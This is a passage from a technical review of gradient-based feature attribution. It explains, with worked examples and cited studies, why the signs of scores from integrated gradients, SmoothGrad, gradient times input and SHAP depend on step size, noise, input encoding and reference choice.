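| 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.07 | −0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.2 |

With a reference point of 1, integrated gradients multiplies the average slope between 1 and 0.2, which is −0.2, by $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. The score is +0.16, which equals $f(0.2) - f(1)$, as completeness requires. It is positive because the output is higher at 0.2 than at 1, and it matches the sign of the raw gradient only by coincidence. Anyone who took the score as advice to raise the feature would get a lower output than at 0.2 once they went past 0.8.

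The second-order term of the Taylor expansion roughly shows how far a slope can be trusted. A change of $\delta$ alters the output by about $\delta f'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 f''(x)$, and where the two terms have opposite signs, they cancel at a distance of $2|f'(x)| / |f''(x)|$. Here that is $2 \times 0.6 / 2 = 0.6$, the distance from 0.2 to 0.8. A weak gradient where the function bends sharply is therefore reliable only for a tiny step. The formula doesn't help with networks built only from ReLUs and linear layers, because their slope stays constant until a unit switches on or off and then jumps.

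### How far the average reaches

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) makes the step size explicit by describing each gradient explanation in three parts: a distribution of altered inputs, the gradient at each of them, and the mean of either the gradients or their squares. The raw gradient uses only the original input. SmoothGrad uses copies with random noise added, and integrated gradients uses points spread evenly along the line from the original input to the reference point.

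Each distribution has a scale, $\sigma$. For integrated gradients, $\sigma$ is the fraction of the line that the average covers, so $\sigma = 0.5$ stops halfway to the reference point and the standard method has $\sigma = 1$. In the example above, the average slope is $0.6 - 0.8\sigma$, which is positive below $\sigma = 0.75$ and negative above it. At $\sigma = 0.75$ the slope is zero, so the feature would look irrelevant. Mehrpanah and colleagues make the general point that if the average varies continuously with $\sigma$ and changes sign, some value of $\sigma$ must give the feature a score of zero.

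Their Proposition 2 states that the sign of the gradient in integrated gradients depends on the perturbation level. The proof works with the Fourier transform, which breaks a function down into waves of different frequencies. It assumes that the output depends on each pixel through one even wave, a cosine, and arrives at a product of two sines, which can be positive or negative depending on $\sigma$. Ordinary calculus gives such a product too. If $d$ is the distance from the pixel's value $x$ to the reference value, the average slope of $\cos(2\pi\omega u)$ over the first part of the line is

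$$\frac{\cos\big(2\pi\omega(x + \sigma d)\big) - \cos(2\pi\omega x)}{\sigma d} = -\frac{2}{\sigma d}\,\sin(\pi\omega\sigma d)\,\sin\big(\pi\omega(2x + \sigma d)\big)$$

With $\omega = 1$, a pixel value of 0.25 and a reference value of 1, the average slope is −4 over the first third of the line, 0 over the first two thirds, and +1.33 over the whole line.

The published derivation also assumes that the network responds linearly to the distribution of altered inputs. Mehrpanah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, which is most plausible when the alterations stay close to the original input. Integrated gradients goes as far as the reference point, so the assumption is least plausible there. The calculus version doesn't need this assumption, and one example is enough to prove that the sign can change. Neither version shows how often it changes in a trained network, where pixels interact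 and the output contains many frequencies at once. Mehrpanah and colleagues' maps for ResNet50 mark pixels whose sign differs between settings, for both SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but these are examples and don't measure how often the sign changes overall.

They conclude that a negative gradient need not reflect a negative contribution to the prediction. This is true, but the proof uses "contribution" in an unusual sense. It counts a pixel's contribution as positive when the pixel's Fourier coefficient is positive, even though a cosine with a positive coefficient falls as often as it rises. The proof therefore doesn't show that integrated gradients give the wrong sign to a feature that always raises the output.

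Squaring the gradients before averaging them removes the sign altogether. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared the two summaries by adding pixels to an image or deleting them from it, most important first, and tracking the model's output. Insertion scores should be high and deletion scores low. These are the results for a vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet images:

| Altered inputs | Insertion, gradients | Insertion, squared | Deletion, gradients | Deletion, squared |
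|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.230 | 0.375 | 0.213 | 0.209 |
| Integrated gradients, average slope only | 0.227 | 0.401 | 0.210 | 0.186 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied by the input | 0.227 | 0.396 | 0.239 | 0.211 |

Squaring helped in every row, and much more for insertion than for deletion. The unsquared methods ranked pixels from the most negative gradient to the most positive, so the pixels with the largest positive gradients came last. Squaring moves pixels with large gradients of either sign to the front. The gain is good evidence that these pixels matter to the prediction, but weaker evidence that the signs are noise, since any signed ranking would put one group of influential pixels at the end.

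### What noise cancels

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. For $x(1 - x)$ at $x = 0.2$, the average remains 0.6 because the slope falls at a steady rate, so copies above 0.2 offset copies below it.

The result is different for $a - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, the earlier example in which the slope on $a$ flips from +1 to −1 once $a + b$ exceeds 1. At $a = b = 0.5$, the input is on the boundary. Symmetric noise puts half the copies on each side, so the average gradient for $a$ is zero, although the slope has a magnitude of 1 at practically every copy and the mean of the squared gradients is 1. Moving $a$ by 0.2 in either direction lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.3, so the feature is at a peak and the model clearly uses it. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove more generally that averaging gradients over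 symmetric noise keeps only the part of a function that rises on one side of the input and falls on the other, and cancels any part that does the same on both sides.

Cancellation can also improve a score. Suppose a model has a steady upward trend with a small, rapid ripple on top:

$$f(u) = u - \frac{3}{20\pi}\sin(20\pi u)$$

The ripple is less than 0.05 high, and raising $u$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. Yet the slope at $u = 0$ is $1 - 3 = -2$. Differentiation multiplies each wave by its frequency, so even a small ripple can outweigh the trend in the gradient. Averaging over noise suppresses the fastest waves most. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the average slope is about −1.5. It reaches zero when the standard deviation is about 0.024, and at 0.05 it is +0.98, close to the trend. A negative raw gradient that turns positive under modest noise may therefore come from a ripple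 of this kind. The sign change alone doesn't prove it, because the average also includes the model's behavior at more distant inputs.

Some of the rapid variation in saliency maps comes from the network's architecture. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) studied how sharply gradients vary from one pixel to the next. This is a different kind of frequency from the ripple above, although Mehrpanah and colleagues report that the two tend to occur together. A main source of the pixel-to-pixel variation was max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of a layer. On the backward pass, the position that held that value gets the whole derivative and the others get zero, which leaves a checkerboard in the gradient. An untrained ResNet50 had a similar pattern, so training isn't the cause. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced it.

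The remedy from Muzellec and colleagues, FORGrad, removes the highest spatial frequencies from the gradient. For each network and method, they choose the cut-off that gives the best faithfulness, defined as the insertion score minus the deletion score. On ResNet50, with images not used to choose the cut-off, faithfulness rose from 0.18 to 0.28 for plain saliency, from 0.24 to 0.31 for integrated gradients and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. It stayed at 0.36 for SquareGrad, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies. A second measure, which correlates scores with the effect of masking random sets of pixels, hardly changed for most methods. They think this measure is biased towards high frequencies.

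Muzellec and colleagues also found that filtered gradients predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the originals, so what the filter removes seems to be of little use even locally. The filter blends each pixel's gradient with those of its neighbours, so a lone pixel at −1 surrounded by pixels at +2 would probably come out positive. The study tested pixel rankings, not signs, but its results suggest that isolated minus signs in a checkerboard pattern are unreliable.

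### A spike near the end of the path

With a trained network, it is hard to tell whether an odd score comes from the explanation method or from something odd the network learned. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *WOMBAT* by setting the weights by hand. They built 14 graph neural networks, which treat a molecule's atoms as points and pass messages between them along its bonds. Each detects one chemical motif, a particular arrangement of atoms, and none made a mistake across millions of molecules.

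Integrated gradients did better than the other six methods tested. In the networks whose output was limited to between 0 and 1, it ranked every atom in the motif above every atom outside it for 11 of the 14 motifs, in all the test molecules. For the Pattern 4 motif, however, it got the ranking wrong in about 15% of cases. In one molecule, a carbon atom outside the motif scored higher than two of the atoms inside it.

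Along the path from an all-zero reference point to the molecule, this carbon's gradient spikes only near the end. The spike begins when the features are at about 96% of their final values and peaks at about 98%. Matuszek and colleagues traced it to a unit that checks whether a nitrogen atom has at least four carbon neighbours. A message between two atoms is the product of three quantities, for the sender, the receiver and the bond. If all features are scaled by $\alpha$, each message is $\alpha^3$ and the unit's value is

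$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$$

The unit stays at zero until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91. After that, a small increase in any of the four carbons, including the one outside the motif, raises the unit's value. Slightly further along the path, the effect passes through the later layers to the output. Integrated gradients adds this brief response to the score of the carbon outside the motif.

With the rest of the molecule intact, the network detects the motif whether this carbon is fully present or fully absent. If the carbon is only partly present, the output can drop to 0, reversing the prediction. The network has one circuit for nitrogens with three carbon neighbours and another for nitrogens with four, and a partial carbon apparently activates neither. In a molecule with a different motif, Pattern 5, a misranked carbon had no effect on the output, however much of it was present, as long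 as the other atoms were fully present.

These scores are misleadingly large, but they can't show a reversed sign because they add up the absolute values of each atom's features. The same kind of brief response could make a signed score negative if the slope in that part of the path were negative. Matuszek and colleagues make no claim about how common such spikes are in trained networks, and hand-built logic with sharp thresholds may well produce more of them.

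### Why the score cannot reveal the slope

For another motif, Matuszek and colleagues built two networks that make identical predictions on molecules. In one, redundant calculations caused integrated gradients to spread the score to atoms outside the motif. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves how far attribution scores can diverge from a model's behavior.

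The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Complete methods here include those that compare the output with its average over several reference points. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over every order in which features could be added.

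Some of the reference values must also lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The family of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

Suppose a user sees only the score and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Treat "rises" as the default answer. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping that answer, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that for any decision rule based on the score,

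$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss that ignores the score achieves equality, so no rule can beat guessing.

Two models with opposite slopes around the input can have the same score, even with only one feature. Let the input be 0.2 and the reference point 1, and suppose both models give 0 at the input and 0.5 at the reference point. Between 0.1 and 0.3, one model has a slope of +1 and the other a slope of −1. Completeness requires both scores to be $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. The proof generalises this example by constructing a model with any given local behaviour and any given score.

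The guarantee is for the worst case, and training may rarely produce such functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at an average over very simple models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, the sign of a complete and linear score differed from the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of the models. For $n = 2$ and reference values with mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the slope is $2a - 1$ and the score is $0.4a - 1$. The slope is positive and the score negative exactly when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which is the only way the signs can disagree here and happens for about 30% of the models. This percentage depends on how the reference values are distributed. With a single reference value of 0.8, it would be only about 2%.

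The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets: five tables, such as credit applications and the chemistry of wines, and three sets of small images. To find the true direction of a feature's effect, they made 20 copies of an example, shifted the feature by up to 10% of its range in both directions, and compared the average output for copies above the original value with the average for those below it. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs around the input, sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, so even the raw gradient gave little indication of how changing a pixel by that much would affect the output.

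This doesn't make the scores of integrated gradients wrong, because they compare the input with the reference point, while the experiment tested a change near the input. When a feature is below its reference value, a positive integrated gradient implies a negative average slope, as in the first example. No value in the dataset is below its feature's minimum, which may partly explain why integrated gradients usually did better with each feature's minimum as the reference point than with its mean.

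*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scoring features one by one fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. This would mean that the problem is not limited to complicated models, although *Impossibility Theorems* might suggest that it is.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. They prove a guarantee for the question of whether the output responds to a feature anywhere within a distance $\delta$. If the model's slope never exceeds $L$, a response of size $\varepsilon$ can't be an arbitrarily narrow spike, so random sampling will eventually hit it. A test with $n$ evaluations never raises a false alarm and detects the response with a probability of at least

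$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If $2\varepsilon / L\delta$ is 0.1, 22 evaluations give a 90% chance of detection. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially when several features vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, it takes an estimated 20,000 or so evaluations to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, an output change of more than 1% from a 5% change in the pixels.

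### Agreement between methods and between models

People often compare several explanation methods and trust a sign if the methods agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 19 regarded opposite signs on a top feature as a disagreement. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

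Krishna and colleagues define sign agreement as the share of two methods' top $k$ features that appear in both lists with the same sign. When LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores, both scored whole regions of photographs for ResNet-18, their sign agreement was 0.922. The lists shared 95.4% of their features, so about 97% of the shared features had matching signs. This is high, but both methods switch regions on and off and fit a linear model to the results, so they may also make the same errors.

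On photographs, one study compared gradient methods by rank correlation across all pixels rather than by sign agreement, because a list of top pixels means little. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. On tables of criminal justice and credit data, the raw gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but pairs drawn from different groups disagreed. The first group measures local slopes, while the second compares the input with a reference point, so opposite signs from the two groups aren't evidence that either has failed.

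On news articles, most pairs of methods matched in both sign and exact rank on fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. Because the ranks also had to match, this low figure reveals little about the signs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between methods a training objective. In a model trained that way, signs match partly because of the training, so a match is weaker evidence that any one sign is right.

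Signs can also differ between models that perform equally well. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose asserting only what all models with good performance agree on, defining good performance as a training loss below a chosen limit. Applied to signs, this means calling a feature's contribution negative only if it is negative in every such model.

The paper illustrates the problem with five neural networks trained on artificial data with four features, the last of which did not affect the answer. All five predicted well. For one input, the useless feature's SHAP score averaged −0.15 across the networks, with a variance of 0.12. If five scores have that average and none are above zero, their variance can be at most 0.09, so at least one network must have given the feature a positive score. Under the rule, the feature gets no sign. The third feature, which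 does raise the answer, averaged 2.23 with a variance of 0.10, and similar arithmetic shows that all five of its scores were positive.

The rule suits someone who wants to learn about the data through a model. It is too cautious for explaining one model's decision, because a feature may well have lowered an applicant's score in a bank's model even if it would not in a retrained version. The rule is also hard to apply in full to neural networks. Laberge and colleagues provide methods for linear and additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but the practical option for a neural network is to retrain it several times, which samples only a few of the possible models.

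### Sweeping the feature in both directions

Plotting the output as one feature moves through a range of values on both sides of its current value, with the other features held fixed, shows the sign for a change of realistic size. Bilodeau and colleagues used 20 values within 10% of the feature's range in the data, which is a reasonable starting point. They found similar results for ranges from 1% to 50%, but with smaller steps, numerical rounding sometimes left the output unchanged. If the question is about the prediction, the output to plot is the log-probability or the difference between two logits.

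| Shape of the plot | What it means for the sign |
|---|---|
| Falls steadily from left to right | The negative slope holds over the whole range |
| Falls at first, then climbs above the starting level | The sign depends on the size of the increase, so report the crossing point |
| Drops on both sides | The feature is near a peak, and a gradient near zero doesn't make it irrelevant |
| Small ripples on a clear trend | The raw gradient may have the wrong sign for any sizeable change |
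| Flat | The model does not respond to this feature alone within the range |

The function $x(1 - x)$ rises from zero at $x = 0$ to a peak at 0.5, then falls back to zero at 1. At 0.2 it is still rising, so the raw gradient is positive, at +0.6. It returns to the same value at 0.8 and keeps falling, so the average slope from 0.2 to 1 is negative, at −0.2. The integrated gradient from a baseline of 0 is +0.16, which is how much the function rises between 0 and 0.2.

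A sweep takes about 20 forward passes per feature, which is practical for a table of measurements but not for every pixel of a photograph. For a photograph, it makes more sense to brighten and darken a whole region, or to sweep only the features whose signs someone intends to act on. If another feature might control the sign, as $b$ does in $a - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, the sweep needs repeating at a few values of that feature. Near the ends of the range, a value that is ordinary on its own can be impossible in combination with the rest of the input, and the model's output there may be a poor guide to its behavior on real inputs.

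## How shifting the input or the reference point changes the sign

Gradient times input and integrated gradients both multiply a slope by a number taken from the input, and that number depends on where the scale puts zero. A black pixel, for example, is 0 in one encoding and −1 in another. Changing the encoding can therefore turn a positive score negative even if the model's output stays the same for every picture.

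### The input shift, line by line

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, demonstrated this with two networks that behave identically. A unit in a network's first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, the bias:

$$z = w \cdot x + b$$

Add a vector $m$ to every input in the dataset. It may contain a different number for each pixel, but it is the same vector for every image. With no other change, the unit would now compute $w \cdot x + w \cdot m + b$, which is off by $w \cdot m$. Subtracting $w \cdot m$ from the bias corrects this:

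$$z_{\text{new}} = w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b = z$$

After the same correction to every first-layer unit, the later layers receive the same values as before, so the outputs are the same for every image. The raw gradient is also the same, because the weights have not changed and the same ReLUs are active. There is no retraining, so training can't introduce chance differences.

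A pixel with a value of 0.9 and a gradient of 2 has a gradient-times-input score of +1.8. If the input is shifted by −1 and the gradient stays at 2, the pixel's value becomes −0.1 and its score becomes −0.2. Deleting negative scores would keep this pixel in the first map and remove it from the second.

The missing 2 points have gone into the bias. If the output is $2x$ in the first encoding, it is $2x_{\text{new}} + 2$ in the second, and the same total of 1.8 now consists of −0.2 from the pixel and 2 from the constant. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that any ReLU network's output splits up in this way:

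$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

The FullGrad method adds the bias terms to the saliency map, so the map accounts for the whole output in either input encoding. However, how the output is divided between pixels and biases still depends on the encoding.

Many image classifiers shift their input by subtracting the average colour of the training set before the first layer. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.3, the average is 0.45 and the slope is 2, gradient times input is +0.6 before the subtraction and −0.3 after it. Rescaling the input by a positive factor doesn't change the score, because it multiplies the value and divides the slope by the same amount.

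### Digits, a checkerboard and a cat

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on the MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They made a second network by shifting every pixel by −1, so that values ran from −1 to 0, and correcting the biases for the shift. Both networks were 98.3% accurate.

They compared the two networks' maps for several methods, including PatternNet and Deep Taylor decomposition. PatternNet looks for the input patterns that stimulate a network's units. Deep Taylor decomposition works like LRP, but divides each unit's share relative to a chosen reference point.

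| Method | Same map after the shift? |
|---|---|
| Raw gradient | yes |
| Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet | yes |
| Gradient times input | no |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero reference | no |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | yes |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, all-zero reference (equivalent to LRP) | no |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution reference | yes |

Shifting the input affected SmoothGrad in the same way as the underlying method. Its maps stayed the same when it averaged raw gradients and changed when it averaged gradient times input.

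The two results for integrated gradients depend on what each reference image represents after the shift. In the original encoding, an all-zero image is black. In the shifted encoding, black is −1 and zero is white, so the all-zero reference became a completely white image. White strokes matched this reference and scored close to zero, while the black background differed from it by −1 and could receive scores of either sign. For their black reference, Kindermans and colleagues used the lowest pixel value in the dataset after the shift, so this reference moved from 0 to −1 along with the data.

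That protection works only if every pixel shifts by the same amount. In a second test, $m$ was a checkerboard. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the pixels in alternate squares and nothing to the others. The lowest value in the dataset is still 0, so the black reference is still all zeros, but an empty background pixel in a raised square is now 0.5. If the average slope there is −2, the pixel's score goes from 0 to −1. The checkerboard appeared in the maps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with either reference.

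With a reference at the dataset's minimum, no pixel can be below its reference value. In a linear model, the checkerboard can therefore create negative scores where there were none, but it can't turn a positive score negative. With an all-zero reference, it can also turn positive scores negative.

For the last demonstration, Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat by hand and calculated the shift that would make it appear as the explanation of one particular digit. If $\hat{s}$ is the score they wanted each pixel to have, the shift is

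$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f / \partial x} - x$$

The shifted pixel equals $\hat{s}$ divided by the gradient, so multiplying it by the gradient gives $\hat{s}$. The shift was limited to between −0.3 and 0.3, because otherwise only the cat would have been visible. The cat then appeared in the maps from gradient times input, integrated gradients with either reference, and deep Taylor decomposition with an all-zero reference.

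The limit also restricts which signs can change. The pixel with value 0.9 and gradient 2 can drop only to 0.6, which lowers its score from 1.8 to 1.2, so it stays positive. A background pixel at 0 with the same gradient can receive any score from −0.6 to +0.6, so whoever designs the shift can choose its sign. Kindermans and colleagues point out that people would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit image, but might miss an equally false explanation of an audio or language model.

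### Moving the reference with the data

If the input becomes $x + m$, the reference point should become $x' + m$, so that the difference between them is still $x - x'$. For the pixel with value 0.9, a black reference moves from 0 to −1 and the score is $2 \times (-0.1 - (-1)) = 1.8$, as before. With integrated gradients, every point on the line between the reference and the input also moves by $m$, and the shifted network has the same gradient at each new point as the original had at the old one. The scores are therefore identical for any constant shift, including the checkerboard and the cat.

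*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) makes this reply explicitly, arguing that the original comparison was unfair because the black reference moved with the input while the all-zero reference stayed fixed. When the experiment applied the same shift to the all-zero reference, the explanation no longer changed, even with a cross-shaped shift that varied from pixel to pixel.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proved the result before the dispute began, for a family of methods that includes the Aumann–Shapley rule for sharing costs, from which integrated gradients descends. The proof also covers changes of unit. Multiplying a feature by $c$ divides its slope by $c$ and multiplies its distance from the reference by $c$, so the two changes cancel. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list this property among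 their axioms as Affine Scale Invariance and illustrate it with a model that takes a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Changing the units of an input can flip the sign of its gradient-times-input score. If the output is half the temperature in Celsius and the temperature is −4 °C, gradient times input gives −2. In Fahrenheit the same temperature is 24.8 degrees and the slope is 0.5/1.8, or about 0.28, so gradient times input gives +6.9. With freezing point as the reference in both cases, the Fahrenheit score is $(24.8 - 32) \times 0.5/1.8 = -2$, the same as in Celsius. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives an example with real data, a six-feature model of house prices in New Taipei City. With the average house as the reference, integrated gradients gave identical scores for the raw and normalised inputs.

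So the reply succeeds against these examples. It also shows that a saliency map can be complete, meaning that it accounts for the whole output, and still pass the shift test, since integrated gradients with a moving reference does both. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that failures like those of Kindermans and colleagues may be unavoidable, but their theorem proves only that a complete map can't stay constant throughout a region where the model is linear. In their own example, two inputs in the same linear region, (4, 4) and (1.5, 1.5), get integrated gradients of (10, 6) and (2.5, 3.5), so the ranking of the features reverses although the slopes at the two inputs are the same.

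The reply does assume that the reference really moves. Someone who receives a network and its data in an unfamiliar encoding may not know what $m$ was. Whether a reference follows the data depends on how it is computed:

| Reference point | Follows a uniform shift | Follows a patterned shift |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | no | no |
| Noise from a fixed range | no | no |
| The lowest value in the whole dataset, at every pixel | yes | no |
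| A blurred copy of the input | yes, except perhaps at the edges | no |
| Each pixel's own average or minimum over the dataset | yes | yes |
| Another real example in the same encoding | yes | yes |

PatternAttribution, the only reference point that passed all the tests on digits, belongs with the last two. It uses the covariance between the pixels and each unit's output, which measures how they vary together, and adding a constant to a pixel doesn't change a covariance. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data to cancel the shift would have kept many of the methods from failing, but they wanted a way of choosing references that didn't rely on fixing each case separately.

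### A grey pixel between black and white

Two references can both shift exactly with the input and still give scores of opposite sign. Suppose a grey pixel has a value of 0.4 and the model's slope for it is always 2. Against a black reference (0), its score is $2 \times (0.4 - 0) = +0.8$. Against a white one (1), it is $2 \times (0.4 - 1) = -1.2$. Both scores are correct, since brightening the pixel from black to grey raises the output by 0.8 and darkening it from white to grey lowers it by 1.2. Adding −1 to the pixel and to both references leaves both scores unchanged.

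The sign of an integrated gradient is the sign of $x_i - x'_i$ multiplied by the sign of the average slope. Moving the reference from below the feature's value to above it changes the sign of $x_i - x'_i$. In a linear model, this reverses the sign of the score. In a nonlinear model, the average slope may also change sign, as it did for $x(1-x)$, and the score then keeps its original sign.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that when a model recognises a blackbird, the bird's black pixels all score zero against a black reference image because they match it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a more worrying example, a health model that has correctly learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. With an all-zero reference, a blood sugar of 0 scores zero even though it would be fatal. The same reference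 compares patients with ordinary readings to a fatal one, so it is a poor way to represent missing information.

The article goes through several alternatives for images. Each makes the difference $x_i - x'_i$ negative under its own conditions, and if the pixel's average slope is positive, its score is then negative as well:

| Reference image | A pixel is below its reference value when |
|---|---|
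| Black | never |
| White | it is anything but pure white |
| Farthest valid image from the input | it is darker than mid-grey |
| Blurred copy | it is darker than its surroundings |
| Random noise | the noise there happens to be brighter |

With a blurred reference, a minus sign may reflect a dark outline, and with a single noise image, it may disappear when the noise is redrawn. Averaging over many noise images removes this dependence on a single draw. *Visualizing the Impact* also describes expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over references drawn from a distribution, typically the training data.

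In a linear model, averaging a feature's scores over any set of references gives the same score as using the mean of those references, so the sign shows which side of the mean the feature is on. For the grey pixel, the scores against black and white average −0.2, the same as the score against a reference of 0.5. A pixel at 0.6 would get +0.2. Averaging makes the choice of reference less arbitrary, but we still have to choose which references to average over. *Visualizing the Impact* raises the question of whether choosing a distribution merely postpones the problem.

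### One temperature map, four references

A climate study offers the clearest real case of signs that depend on the reference. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a small network on simulated maps of annual temperature, each with 10,512 grid points. From one map, the network estimates the global mean temperature with the year-to-year fluctuations removed. For the simulated year 2022 it gave 15.4 °C. They explained this single prediction against four reference maps:

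| Reference map | Network's output for it | Total to divide among grid points | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 | mostly positive, largely between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 | positive, mostly in the midlatitudes |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 | small, strongest over the north Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 | negative over most of the globe |

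Completeness explains the general pattern, because the scores must sum to a negative total when the reference is warmer than 2022. The Himalayas have a strong positive score against the nineteenth century and a strong negative one against the end of the twenty-first, and they matter to the network in both comparisons. Their negative score means they help make 2022 cooler than the future. But they hardly stand out against 0 °C, so the choice of reference also affects which regions seem important.

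Mamalakis and colleagues got almost the same maps from integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, when both used the same reference. They warn that comparing methods with different references creates disagreements that have nothing to do with the methods. Gradient times input is easy to misuse because it always compares the input with zero, and users are often unaware of this.

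They think a single reference should be enough for classifiers, provided it contains no information and favours no class. Later work gives reason to doubt this.

### Neutral references that remove the minus signs

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a neutral baseline. With two classes, an input is neutral if the network gives each class a probability of 0.5, so every point on the decision boundary is neutral. In the paper's experiments, different boundary points used as baselines produced different sets of scores for the same input, some all positive and others mixed, so neutrality alone doesn't determine the sign.

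They recommend the boundary point closest to the input, within the region where real data lies. To find candidates, their algorithm starts from an example and steps towards a randomly chosen example of the opposite class, taking smaller steps as the probability nears 0.5. It turns back if it crosses the boundary, and stops when the probability is within a set tolerance of 0.5. The line from the nearest boundary point to the input also doesn't cross the boundary again. They regard such second crossings as a source of misleading gradients.

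This choice can rule out negative scores. The shortest route from a flat boundary to an input on its positive side runs along the gradient, so each feature's difference from the reference has the same sign as its slope, and their product can't be negative. For example, take the earlier function $2a - 3b$, with the boundary at an output of 0. At $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the output is 0.5, and the nearest boundary point is at about $a = 0.92$ and $b = 0.62$. The input is therefore higher than the reference in $a$, which has a positive slope, and lower in $b$, which has a negative slope, so both scores are positive.

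| Feature | Slope | Score against zero | Score against the nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | +2.00 | +0.15 |
| $b$ | −3 | −1.50 | +0.35 |

Both sets of scores add up to 0.5. The score for $b$ is negative against zero because $b$ lowers the output. It is positive against the boundary point because $b$ is lower in the input than at that point, and a low $b$ favours the class. In real networks the boundary bends and the rule is not exact, but Morasso and colleagues got only positive scores using reference points on the boundary for their artificial datasets, including simulated brain images with 5,290 features.

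They wanted doctors to be able to tell from the sign whether an increase in hippocampal volume, for example, pushes a patient towards the healthy class. A score that is always positive can't show this, so they advise looking separately at the average slope and at the difference from the reference. This advice is sensible for any reference. In the example, the slope of −3 still shows that raising $b$ lowers the output.

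### References from the subject matter

Much of the recent work chooses a reference point from the field of application. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) reject an all-zero reference because no heart produces a constant zero signal. To explain how a network recognises physical activity, they instead use a resting electrocardiogram, because cardiologists compare a recording with the patient's resting state.

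The resting trace has to be aligned in time with the signal, because the voltage rises and falls with every beat. A misaligned trace can be above the signal where it should be below, which gives the difference the wrong sign. Getnet and colleagues slide the resting trace through one heartbeat and keep the position where its product with the signal has the largest absolute value. Taken literally, that rule could also select a position where the two traces run in opposite directions, so a user who cares about signs should check for this.

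*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains classifiers of tissue slides. For a slide with a tumour, it takes its reference from patches of slides without one. A negative score then means that the feature makes this slide look less like a tumour than the healthy patches do. The paper avoids using the dataset's average as a reference because it tends to favour the more common class, and avoids zeros because a zero vector may carry an unintended meaning in the patches' numerical representation.

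A zero reference can also be a deliberate choice. In *BayesGrad*, Akita, Nakago and colleagues (2018) explained predictions of how well molecules dissolve in water by multiplying the gradient by the input minus a reference. They chose zero because it was the average of the assumed distribution of atom features. In their example molecules, groups of atoms that attract water mostly scored positive and groups that repel it mostly scored negative, as chemists would expect. The atoms with negative scores were therefore relevant, as plausible evidence of low solubility, although a few pictures can't show how often this holds.

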